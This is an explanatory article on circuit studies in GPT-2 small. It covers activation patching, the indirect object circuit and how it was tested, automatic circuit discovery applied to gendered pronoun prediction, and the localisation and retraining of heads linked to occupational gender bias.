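# Lesser-Known GPT-2 Circuits for Pronouns, Acronyms, Ordinal Sequences, and Number and Entity Tracking

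## What a circuit study of GPT-2 does and how it is checked

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a score to every possible next piece of text. The smallest member of the family, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Some papers print 117 million, OpenAI's own early miscount.)

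Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal activity, what algorithms it runs. A circuit study does this for one narrow task. The researcher picks something the model does well and looks for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and their connections that carries out the task. The researcher must then show that the subset really does carry it out. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object of a sentence. Smaller studies of pronouns, acronyms, ordered sequences, verb agreement and attribute tracking followed, taking most of their tools and standards from that paper.

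### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 takes in text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. A common word and the space before it usually form one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is a single token with its leading space but splits into "R" and "alph" without it. Circuit researchers tend to build their prompts from single-token words so that positions line up across prompts.

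The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every component reads from and adds to. The model then has 12 layers, each with an attention layer of 12 heads (144 heads in all) followed by a feed-forward layer, or MLP. Components add to the stream without overwriting it, so at any depth it equals its starting value plus everything earlier components have added. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry.

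Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. The first, MLP0, turns a token's embedding into a richer representation that later components use. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any task whose answer depends on an earlier word must involve them.

What a head does splits into two parts. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. The head gives each position j, up to and including i, the score

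x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds to position i the vector

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

(GPT-2 also normalises the vectors and rescales the scores, which does not change the logic.) The first matrix, the head's QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, its OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends there. Researchers can study the two separately, so most explanations of individual heads in this literature have two parts.

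The split also has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues found in a model with only one attention layer. Suppose one head raises the chance of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the OV circuit turns "keep" into a boost for "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit records which ending goes with which preposition, so the head also boosts "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often saw such errors.

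Heads go by two numbers, layer and head, both counted from zero. Head 9.6 is attention head 6 in layer 9.

### The logit difference

Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", and the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The logit of "Mary" alone would be a poor measure of whether the model does it, since a component that boosts every name would raise that score too. Researchers use the logit difference instead:

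d = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If only the two names compete, with logits a and b, the probability of "Mary" is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

A logit difference of 0 means that the two names are equally likely, and a negative difference means that the wrong name is more likely. A difference of 2 gives the right name a probability of about 88 percent when only the two names are compared. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, which corresponds to 97 percent. The right name was more likely than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of cases. Its probability among all 50,000 tokens averaged only 49 percent, because other tokens also receive some probability.

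An average like this can hide failures on particular names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports testing GPT-2 small on about 9 million prompts, covering every combination of the original names, places and objects with one family of sentence templates. The model failed for a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa".

The logit difference d measures a component's contribution more directly than probability does. The residual stream is a sum, and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so each component's contribution appears as an amount added to d. A head that adds 2 to d moves the two-way probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if d started at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if d started at 4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most where they disagree. They also warn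 that d rises equally whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another prompt. It needs a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version that removes or changes the information under study. For the IOI sentence a simple pair is:

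- clean: "John and Mary went to the store. **John** gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "John and Mary went to the store. **Mary** gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: John)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the experiment in the following form.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store every head's output and note d.
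2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note d again, still as "Mary" minus "John". It should now be negative.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt once more, but replace the output of one head with the output stored in step 1. Everything after that head computes as usual.
4. Work out how much of the gap the replacement closed: (d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted).
5. Repeat for each of the 144 heads.

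Suppose d is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after patching. The effect is then 3/6, so this one head's output restores half of the behaviour.

Activations can also be copied from the corrupted run into the clean one, as Wang and colleagues did. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the reverse denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising shows that an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising shows that the behaviour needs it. If a component needs the right signal from both head A and head B, denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect, because B still supplies its signal. Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first,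 and a pair of redundant heads resembles the second, so a study that patches in only one direction can miss parts of the mechanism.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Patching can find only those components whose activations differ between the two prompts. In the pair above, one name occurs twice in both sentences. A head that did nothing except register that some name had been repeated would give the same output in both runs, and patching it would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda set out the options for the clean sentence "John and Mary … John":

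| Names in the corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching can detect |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Identity of the other name | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its place | Components that carry the answer's identity or its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer; it stays in second place | Components that carry its identity, but none that carry only its position |
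| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that respond to the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and the repetition | All the components that matter for the task |

They advise using narrow changes while exploring and broad ones to confirm a finished hypothesis, because a narrow change reveals more about what a component tracks.

Some researchers have corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, so they don't have to write a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another name and got different circuits. With probability as the measure, swapping the name identified one of the three heads that copy the answer into the output and neither of the two heads that detect repetition. Noise identified none of the copying heads and one of the repetition heads. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful to the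 task. On normal prompts this head helps by attending from the second "John" back to the first, but under noise it largely stops doing so. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into a state that never occurs with ordinary text, and they recommend swapping names instead. With either method, testing heads one at a time did not come close to recovering the whole circuit, so other tests are needed to find the rest.

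### Mean ablation and direct effect

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset. This removes only the part of the output that varies from prompt to prompt.

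The dataset used for the average therefore has to vary in the information that the ablation is meant to remove. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the fact that one name occurs twice, since that is true of every such sentence. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes this too. They also kept a separate average for each sentence template, so that a position that always holds a verb, for example, would keep its grammatical information.

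The patching and ablation described so far measure a head's total effect. A head can raise the score of "Mary" directly or supply information to a later head that raises it, and the total effect includes both. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. To measure it, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. They run the model on an IOI sentence, hold every other head at its normal output, replace the tested head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and read off the logits. The feed-forward layers still recompute, so the "direct" effect measured this way includes routes through them. A stricter method, direct logit attribution, measures how far the vector that the head writes points towards one answer's logit and away from the other's.

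Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered d sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally work against the right answer. The next step was to find which heads influence where 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend, then which heads influence those, and so on back towards the input.

### The indirect object circuit

This search ended with 26 heads in 7 classes. (The full paper gives that count; the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the NeurIPS site and the ICLR poster page both give 28.) Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition. Two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy "John" onto the token after the first "John", and four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) then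 attend from the second "John" to that token, which also signals the repetition. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S for "subject") carry the result to the end of the prompt, where it steers three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) away from "John". They carry mostly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser degree, the name itself; in a simple additive fit, position accounts for 2.31 of the logit difference and identity for 0.99. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because this reduces the loss from confident mistakes. Eight backup name mover heads mostly start to copy the answer only when someone ablates the regular name movers.

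All of these are attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers running throughout and did not explain them, which is a gap. Ablating MLP0 alone reverses the sign of d. Ablating any other single feed-forward layer has little effect, but ablating all of them except MLP0 lowers d to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking whether such a list of heads is right. All three use F(C), the average logit difference after mean ablation has removed every head outside the circuit C. M stands for the full model.

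A circuit is **faithful** if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit is usually said to achieve 87 percent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two copies of the same circuit and either one suffices, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Something similar happens in IOI, where ablating all three name movers together lowered d by only 5 percent because the backups compensated. **Completeness** is meant to catch such cases. It requires that removing any subset K of the circuit have similar results in the circuit and in the full model, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. In the two-copy example, if K is the whole first copy, the circuit is empty and fails while the model still works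 using the second copy, so the gap is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check individually. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then used a greedy search to look for the worst case and found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's full logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87 percent, by coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the IOI circuit failed this hardest version of their test.

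**Minimality** means that every component in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some subset K whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is removed first because a head with a backup may look useless until the backup is gone. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, also removing 8.10 lowers d from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop equal to 22 percent of the model's 3.56. Every head in the circuit produced a change of at least 1 percent, though backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just did.

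The first criterion, faithfulness, is weak evidence by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Only the completeness tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. Negative heads make the problem worse. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the entire behaviour, a problem they call unsolved. Later work also disputes how stable such scores are when details of the ablation change.

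Another check is to use the circuit to predict a failure and then test for it. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right answer as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, and the share of cases in which GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. When the inserted sentence named John instead, the share was 0.4 percent, so the rise was not caused simply by adding a sentence. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

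### Why GPT-2 small

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, and the model is small enough that testing all 144 heads one by one takes little compute. Elhage and colleagues had worked with toy models of one or two layers and no feed-forward layers, so finding a circuit in GPT-2 was evidence that the approach could work on a real language model that had not been built for this kind of study.

After 2022, the IOI study itself became a reason to choose GPT-2. Researchers studying a new task in the model could compare their findings with attention heads whose behaviour was already documented, and the code was available. The tutorial for TransformerLens, a widely used software library for this kind of work, uses IOI as its worked example. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 and a compressed six-layer copy of it, still uses the IOI circuit as a reference point, along with another GPT-2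 circuit that compares years.

We don't know whether any of these findings carry over to larger models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small alongside three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, and cautions that such a small, weak model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues' first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, gave an early hint of this. They again found a handful of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

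## Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name

GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", a word that isn't in the prompt. The model therefore can't copy the answer from the prompt, as attention heads do in indirect object identification. It has to infer a gender from "Dave" and carry that information to the end of the prompt.

Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer studied this task in January 2023 at a weekend hackathon on mechanistic interpretability. Their entry, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, ranked first among the submissions for mechanistic interpretability, though on only seven ratings. They claimed to have found the "broad structure" of a circuit and said it needed refining.

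### The prompts

The dataset has 100 prompts, all built like these two:

- "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" (answer: he)
- "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" (answer: she)

GPT-2 splits "isn't" into " isn" and "'t", so it predicts the pronoun at "'t".

The corrupted prompts, which Mathwin and Corlouer call the baseline, have the form "That person is a really great friend, isn't". They contain no name and so no clue to gender. "That person" has as many tokens as "So Dave", so token positions line up across the two prompts.

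Their search tool measured effects by the logit difference. For this task, the natural version is the logit of the matching pronoun minus the logit of the other, which for Dave is logit(he) − logit(she).

### How automatic circuit discovery works

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit by hand, working backwards from the output one group of heads at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turns that search into an algorithm, automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which works as follows.

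1. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge runs from one component to any later component that reads its output. Since all components share the residual stream, edges also skip layers. Each head has three separate inputs: the query (what the attending position looks for), the key (what each position offers to be matched against) and the value (what the head moves). At this level of detail GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.
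2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
3. Start at the output and test the edges that lead into it, one at a time. To test an edge, feed the later component the stored corrupted output of the earlier one. Other components that read the same output still receive the normal version.
4. If the model's predictions barely change, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
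5. Move back to the earlier components and repeat until no edges are left to test. The remaining edges are the circuit.

Step 4 needs a definition of "barely". Let G be the full model's probabilities for the next token and H those of the graph with some edges removed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(G‖H) = Σ_t G(t) log(G(t) / H(t))

is zero when the two agree on every token t and grows as they diverge. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the average divergence by less than a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. An edge whose removal brings it to 0.23 goes, and one whose removal brings it to 0.30 stays. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that usually matches the model less well.

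Mathwin and Corlouer used an early prototype, which Conmy describes in *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*. Unlike the later version, which prunes connections, the prototype builds the circuit up, starting with only the final position. It replaces each incoming connection with its baseline value and adds the connection to the circuit if the logit difference changes by more than the threshold. The user has to mark the important token positions in advance.

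Testing edges one at a time can miss parts of a circuit. Conmy gives the example of five heads that each add 1 to the output. With a threshold of 2, the prototype finds none of them, although together they produce the whole effect. If either of two inputs is enough, the later version, ACDC, removes the first one it tests, because the second is still enough, and then keeps the second. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit.

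ACDC did well on one task that researchers had already analyzed by hand, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 edges, all of which the manual study had also found. It did less well across five known circuits. In one comparison, it averaged 0.596 on a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, while an adapted older method that learns which components to switch off averaged 0.692. Conmy and colleagues also found that all the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and this sensitivity matters a good deal for the pronoun circuit.

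### The components and their proposed roles

Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to Mathwin and Corlouer's 100 prompts with a threshold of 0.05, and describe the resulting circuit in an appendix. They gave the tokens for the name, "is", "person", "isn" and "'t" their own nodes and grouped the other positions together. The main components are these:

| Position | Components | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
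| Name | Head 0.4 and MLP0 | Process the name's embedding and pass the result on |
| Name | MLP3 and MLP5 | Process the name further |
| "is" | Heads 4.3 and 6.0 | Attend to the name and bring information about it to "is" |
| "is" | MLP7 | Takes in more connections than any other node and passes the information on |
| "'t" | Heads 9.7 and 10.9 | Attend to "is" and write the expected gender |
| "'t" | MLP10 and MLP11 | Have the largest direct effect on the output |

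The information therefore takes two steps to reach the end of the prompt, with no head in this account attending directly from "'t" to "Dave". The model first collects it at "is", a word with no gender of its own, and later heads read it from there. Conmy and colleagues call this surprising and regard it as early evidence for what other researchers soon named the summarization motif, in which a model collects information at an intermediate token for later use. They add that a simpler tool such as a saliency map, which scores how much each input word matters, could not have revealed the role of MLP7.

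Feed-forward layers matter more here than in the indirect object circuit. That makes sense, because copying "Dave" can't produce "he", so the model has to associate the name with a gender. A large number of connections shows that a layer is important, but not what it computes. Neither the search nor the follow-up checks established where the model first represents Dave as male. MLP0, MLP3, MLP5 and MLP7 are all candidates, and several of them may contribute.

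### What the scores mean

Mathwin and Corlouer reported that their main circuit achieved 65 percent of the full model's performance with 5 percent of its head-position pairs. They also found a smaller circuit, and another that outperformed the full model despite leaving out much of it.

Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon, thought the 5 percent figure made the result look more impressive than it was. A head and position pair is one head at one token, and most tokens in the sentence probably don't matter for the pronoun. The Dave prompt has 10 tokens, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads give 1,440 pairs, and 5 percent of those is 72. If only the name, "is" and "'t" mattered, we could exclude 1,008 pairs without learning anything about particular heads, and the same 72 would be about 17 percent of the remaining 432. That is still a small part of the model, but the result is less striking.

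Scoring higher than the full model doesn't make the circuit more faithful, because a faithful circuit matches the model's performance. The search most likely left out components that normally lower the correct pronoun's score. The later version of ACDC partly guards against this by comparing whole output distributions, so a circuit that is too confident also counts as diverging from the model. Even with this measure, ACDC recovered the negative heads on the indirect object task only at very small thresholds.

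Mathwin and Corlouer discussed how much the result depended on the threshold, and Nanda singled this out as a useful finding. Different thresholds give different lists of components, and the algorithm provides no way to tell which list is right, so there is no single pronoun circuit to quote.

### The trouble with "That person"

Nanda's main objection was to the baseline. He suspected that a large part of the circuit had little to do with gender. To continue the Dave prompt, the model has to recognise that a pronoun is due, find the name it refers to, and work out which gender goes with that name. Replacing "So Dave" with "That person" can disturb all three at once, so a component may enter the circuit for any of these reasons. He would have used a name of the opposite gender:

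- clean: "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" (answer: he)
- corrupted: "So Sarah is a really great friend, isn't" (answer: she)

Both sentences now have a name in second place, and both call for a gendered pronoun. The two baselines therefore detect different things:

| What a component registers | Changes with "That person"? | Changes with "So Sarah"? |
|---|---|---|
| A gendered pronoun comes next | Possibly | No |
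| The subject is a name, and where it is | Yes | No |
| The name's gender | Yes | Yes |

A head might detect only that the second token is a name. With the "That person" baseline, patching this head could stop later heads from finding Dave and so lower the logit difference, which would make the head look like part of the mechanism for gender. The Sarah baseline excludes the head because Sarah is also a name.

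Logit difference filters out some of the general preference for pronouns, but divergence over the whole vocabulary does not. Neither measure filters out the effect of finding the name, because a model that can't find the name can't use its gender, and the objection is strongest here.

The Sarah baseline also gives a clearer signal. In an invented example, logit(he) − logit(she) is 3 for Dave, −3 for Sarah and 2 for "That person", because the model favours "he" when the prompt has no name. A patch that removed all the information about gender would lower the Dave score by only 1 with the "That person" baseline, but by 6 with Sarah. With the "That person" baseline, prompts with male names could therefore easily hide a component that matters.

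Mathwin and Corlouer found that information passes from the name to "is" as a value, and from "is" to "'t" as a key. A key affects where a head attends, so the second link helps the head at "'t" attend to "is". Nanda found this surprising and guessed that it belonged to some grammatical circuit. If he is right, the link should vanish with the Sarah baseline, since "is" follows a name in both prompts. If the link remains, the model is using something about the particular name to direct its attention, which would be much stranger.

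A full account of the behaviour needs the "That person" baseline as well as an opposite-gender one, which can't reveal the components that locate the name. An opposite-gender baseline also changes the name's identity along with its gender, so a careful study would add a third comparison, between Dave and another man. Using all three would let a researcher distinguish the parts of the circuit that find the name from those that read its gender. With "That person" alone, the circuit is best understood as the route by which a name affects the pronoun, and some of that route may be unrelated to gender.

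### Tests and later work

According to Conmy and colleagues, Mathwin and Corlouer measured how well the isolated circuit performed and ran two other checks. First, they looked at attention in runs with nothing patched and found the expected pattern. Head 0.4 attends from the name to itself, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is". Second, they used path patching on intermediate components, which gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

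The attention patterns at "is" can't distinguish a head that attends to names from one that attends to the previous token, because the name always comes immediately before "is" in this template. Prompts such as "So Dave, as you know, is a really great friend, isn't" would separate the two, because a comma comes before "is" there. Nanda also wanted to see the patterns on the baseline prompts, and how patching the key connections changed them.

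Neither the ACDC appendix nor the project summary describes a trial on sentences of a different form, or a completeness or minimality test like those Wang and colleagues introduced. A score of 65 percent leaves about a third of the behaviour unexplained even on the original prompts, and without a completeness test there is no way to know whether the missing part consists of backups, a second route from the name, or many small contributions below the threshold.

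The hackathon's organisers asked whether anyone on the team wanted to work towards publication, and the answer was ["Maybe"]. Mathwin later published posts as cmathw, including one on a head with several unrelated functions in a four-layer model and one on redesigning attention to make such functions easier to separate. The ACDC appendix is the main follow-up on the pronoun circuit itself, but it kept the "That person" baseline and so did not address Nanda's objection.

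Anyone repeating the search now would probably use a different algorithm. *MIB* found in 2025 that two other families of methods located circuits best: attribution methods, which estimate the importance of components without patching each one separately, and methods that optimise a mask over the model's parts. Either would make it quicker to run the search with several baselines, but researchers would still have to choose those baselines well, because comparing "Dave" with "That person" mixes the effect of using a name with the effect of the name's gender.

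## Predicting a pronoun from an occupation

GPT-2 small tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". Neither sentence gives the person's gender, and the model's preference for "she" after "nurse" comes from associations in its training text. By contrast, "she" is the correct pronoun for "woman" because the word's meaning includes gender. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call the gender of "woman" factual and that of "nurse" stereotypical. They follow common practice in counting the gender of names as factual too, though they admit that guessing a gender from a name can be wrong.

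In the name task, a large logit difference between the two pronouns meant the model was doing well. An occupation doesn't determine the right pronoun, so in this task a large difference measures bias. Most researchers who study this task want to find the components responsible for the bias so they can change them.

### The prompts

Jesse Vig and colleagues built the usual prompt set in 2020. They put 299 occupations into 17 templates such as "The [occupation] said that", which gives 5,083 sentences. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used it to search GPT-2 small, which ranks the stereotypical pronoun above the other in 84 percent of cases. They paired each sentence with one about a person of the opposite gender to the stereotype:

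- clean: "The nurse said that" (stereotype: she); corrupted: "The man said that" (answer: he)
- clean: "The doctor said that" (stereotype: he); corrupted: "The woman said that" (answer: she)

They chose "man" and "woman" to change the prediction as much as possible, which makes important components easier to spot. But the swap changes the kind of evidence as well as the gender, since "man" determines the pronoun, while "nurse" doesn't. If a head's output from the "man" sentence changes the prediction for "nurse", the head could carry only a stereotype about nurses, or the model could also use it to match "he" to "man". To tell these apart, a researcher would have to run a second search on pairs like "woman" and "man" and compare the results.

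### Three ways of choosing components

Chintam and colleagues compared three search methods, all of which patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. They patched only at the last position, where the model predicts the pronoun.

**Causal mediation analysis** scores one component at a time. Vig and colleagues were the first to use it to locate gender bias in GPT-2. It starts from the ratio

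b = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

and measures how much patching component i changes this ratio on average:

NIE(i) = average of (b_patched / b_clean − 1).

NIE stands for natural indirect effect. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" the model gives "she" a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10, so b, the ratio of "he" to "she", is 0.25. If patching one head raises "he" to 0.20 and leaves "she" unchanged, b doubles to 0.5, and the effect on this prompt is 1.

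These scores don't show which set of heads works best together. Taking the k heads with the highest scores is simple but assumes that they act independently. A greedy search adds the best head, rescores the others with that head patched, and repeats, but this takes k full rounds of testing. Chintam and colleagues took the top ten because the effects fell off quickly after that.

The second method was **automatic circuit discovery**, which Conmy and colleagues ran on the name prompts. Here the threshold was a change of 0.01 in the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities. The resulting circuit also contained feed-forward layers, so Chintam and colleagues used only its attention heads when comparing the methods.

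**DiffMask+** is their own method and chooses all the heads together. It gives each of the 144 heads a number m_i between 0 and 1 and replaces the head's output h_i with a mixture

h′_i = (1 − m_i) h_i + m_i h̃_i,

where h̃_i is the head's output on the corrupted sentence. With m_i at 0 the head is untouched, and with m_i at 1 it behaves as if the sentence were about a man. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, known together as the mask, to minimise a sum of three terms:

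1. the probability of the stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the other, which is small when the patched heads reverse the prediction;
2. a penalty on the expected number of heads with a non-zero m_i, aimed at ten;
3. the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and patched predictions, which discourages changes to anything except the pronoun.

A yes-or-no choice for each head has no gradient, so during training the method draws each m_i from a distribution that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or any value in between. DiffMask+ learns one mask for the whole dataset, which is necessary for retraining a fixed set of heads, whereas the older DiffMask predicted a separate mask for every input. After training, Chintam and colleagues kept the ten heads with the highest expected m_i.

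### How far the selections agree

Five heads appeared in all three selections. Three random sets of ten out of 144 would share about 0.05 heads on average, so the overlap isn't luck. But the methods don't confirm each other independently, because all three used the same sentences and the same kind of replacement. Causal mediation and circuit discovery overlapped more with each other than with DiffMask+, four of whose ten heads were in neither of the other sets. Chintam and colleagues suspect the divergence term explains this difference, since only DiffMask+ penalises a head for disturbing other predictions.

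Most of the selected heads are in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers, but mainly with sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The design also partly explains why the selected heads are in late layers, because patching only at the last position finds heads that bring gender to the end of the sentence and misses any that work at "nurse" itself. Chintam and colleagues think that early feed-forward layers first enrich the representation of the occupation and late heads then read from it. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support, as it located gender information mostly in middle feed-forward layers when language models handled clinical tasks. Patching those layers changed the patient descriptions that the models wrote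 and their predictions of a patient's risk of depression.

### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

Chintam and colleagues then retrained parts of GPT-2 small on BUG, a set of 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each condition they updated only the chosen parameters and averaged results over five random seeds.

They used three measures of bias. Each is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs compares a more and a less stereotypical sentence and covers more than occupations. WinoBias sentences contain two occupations and a pronoun, and the grammar determines which occupation the pronoun refers to. The third measure uses the original occupation prompts. They measured general ability with perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting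 the next token, and with BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

| Parts retrained | Perplexity | BLiMP | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2 small) | 23.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| All attention layers | 28.22 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
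| Last four attention layers | 26.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Full circuit from automatic discovery | 32.89 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Heads from automatic discovery | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from causal mediation | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

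CrowS-Pairs gives the best evidence that the searches found heads that contribute to bias. Retraining the DiffMask+ heads lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.55, about a third of the way to 0.5, while retraining ten random heads left it unchanged. On WinoBias, however, the selected heads did no better than random ones, and only retraining the last four attention layers or the whole model gave a statistically significant improvement. On the occupation prompts, which Chintam and colleagues had used to find the heads, the best result was still 0.81, so the retrained model kept most of the bias that the search was meant to locate.

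They also report that narrow retraining does less damage to general language modelling. Perplexity rose by about 17 percent when only the selected heads were retrained and by 44 percent when the whole model was. But it also rose by 17 percent with random heads, and by only 13 percent with the last four attention layers. The smaller damage therefore seems to come from changing fewer parameters, not from the choice of heads, so we can't conclude much from it about whether the search found the right ones.

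The rows for causal mediation and automatic discovery match in every printed digit. That would be surprising for two different sets of heads averaged over five seeds, and Chintam and colleagues don't explain it, so it is safer to count the two rows as one result.

Even a correct search might not show where to retrain. Chintam and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact with causal methods did not predict where editing it would succeed.

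### Other sentences, other models

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, searched for edges instead of heads, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2, a model with about 6.5 billion parameters. They put 320 occupations into two new templates:

- "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded"
- "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised"

For the corrupted version, they tried replacing the occupation with "xyz" and with "broadcaster", the occupation for which the models' predictions were most neutral, and chose "broadcaster". They measured the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next tokens, or of female words for occupations where the predictions leaned female. GPT-2 small's predictions leaned male for 293 of the 320 occupations in the first template. Because this result is so lopsided, much of what the search measures may be a general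 tendency to predict male words rather than associations between gender and particular jobs.

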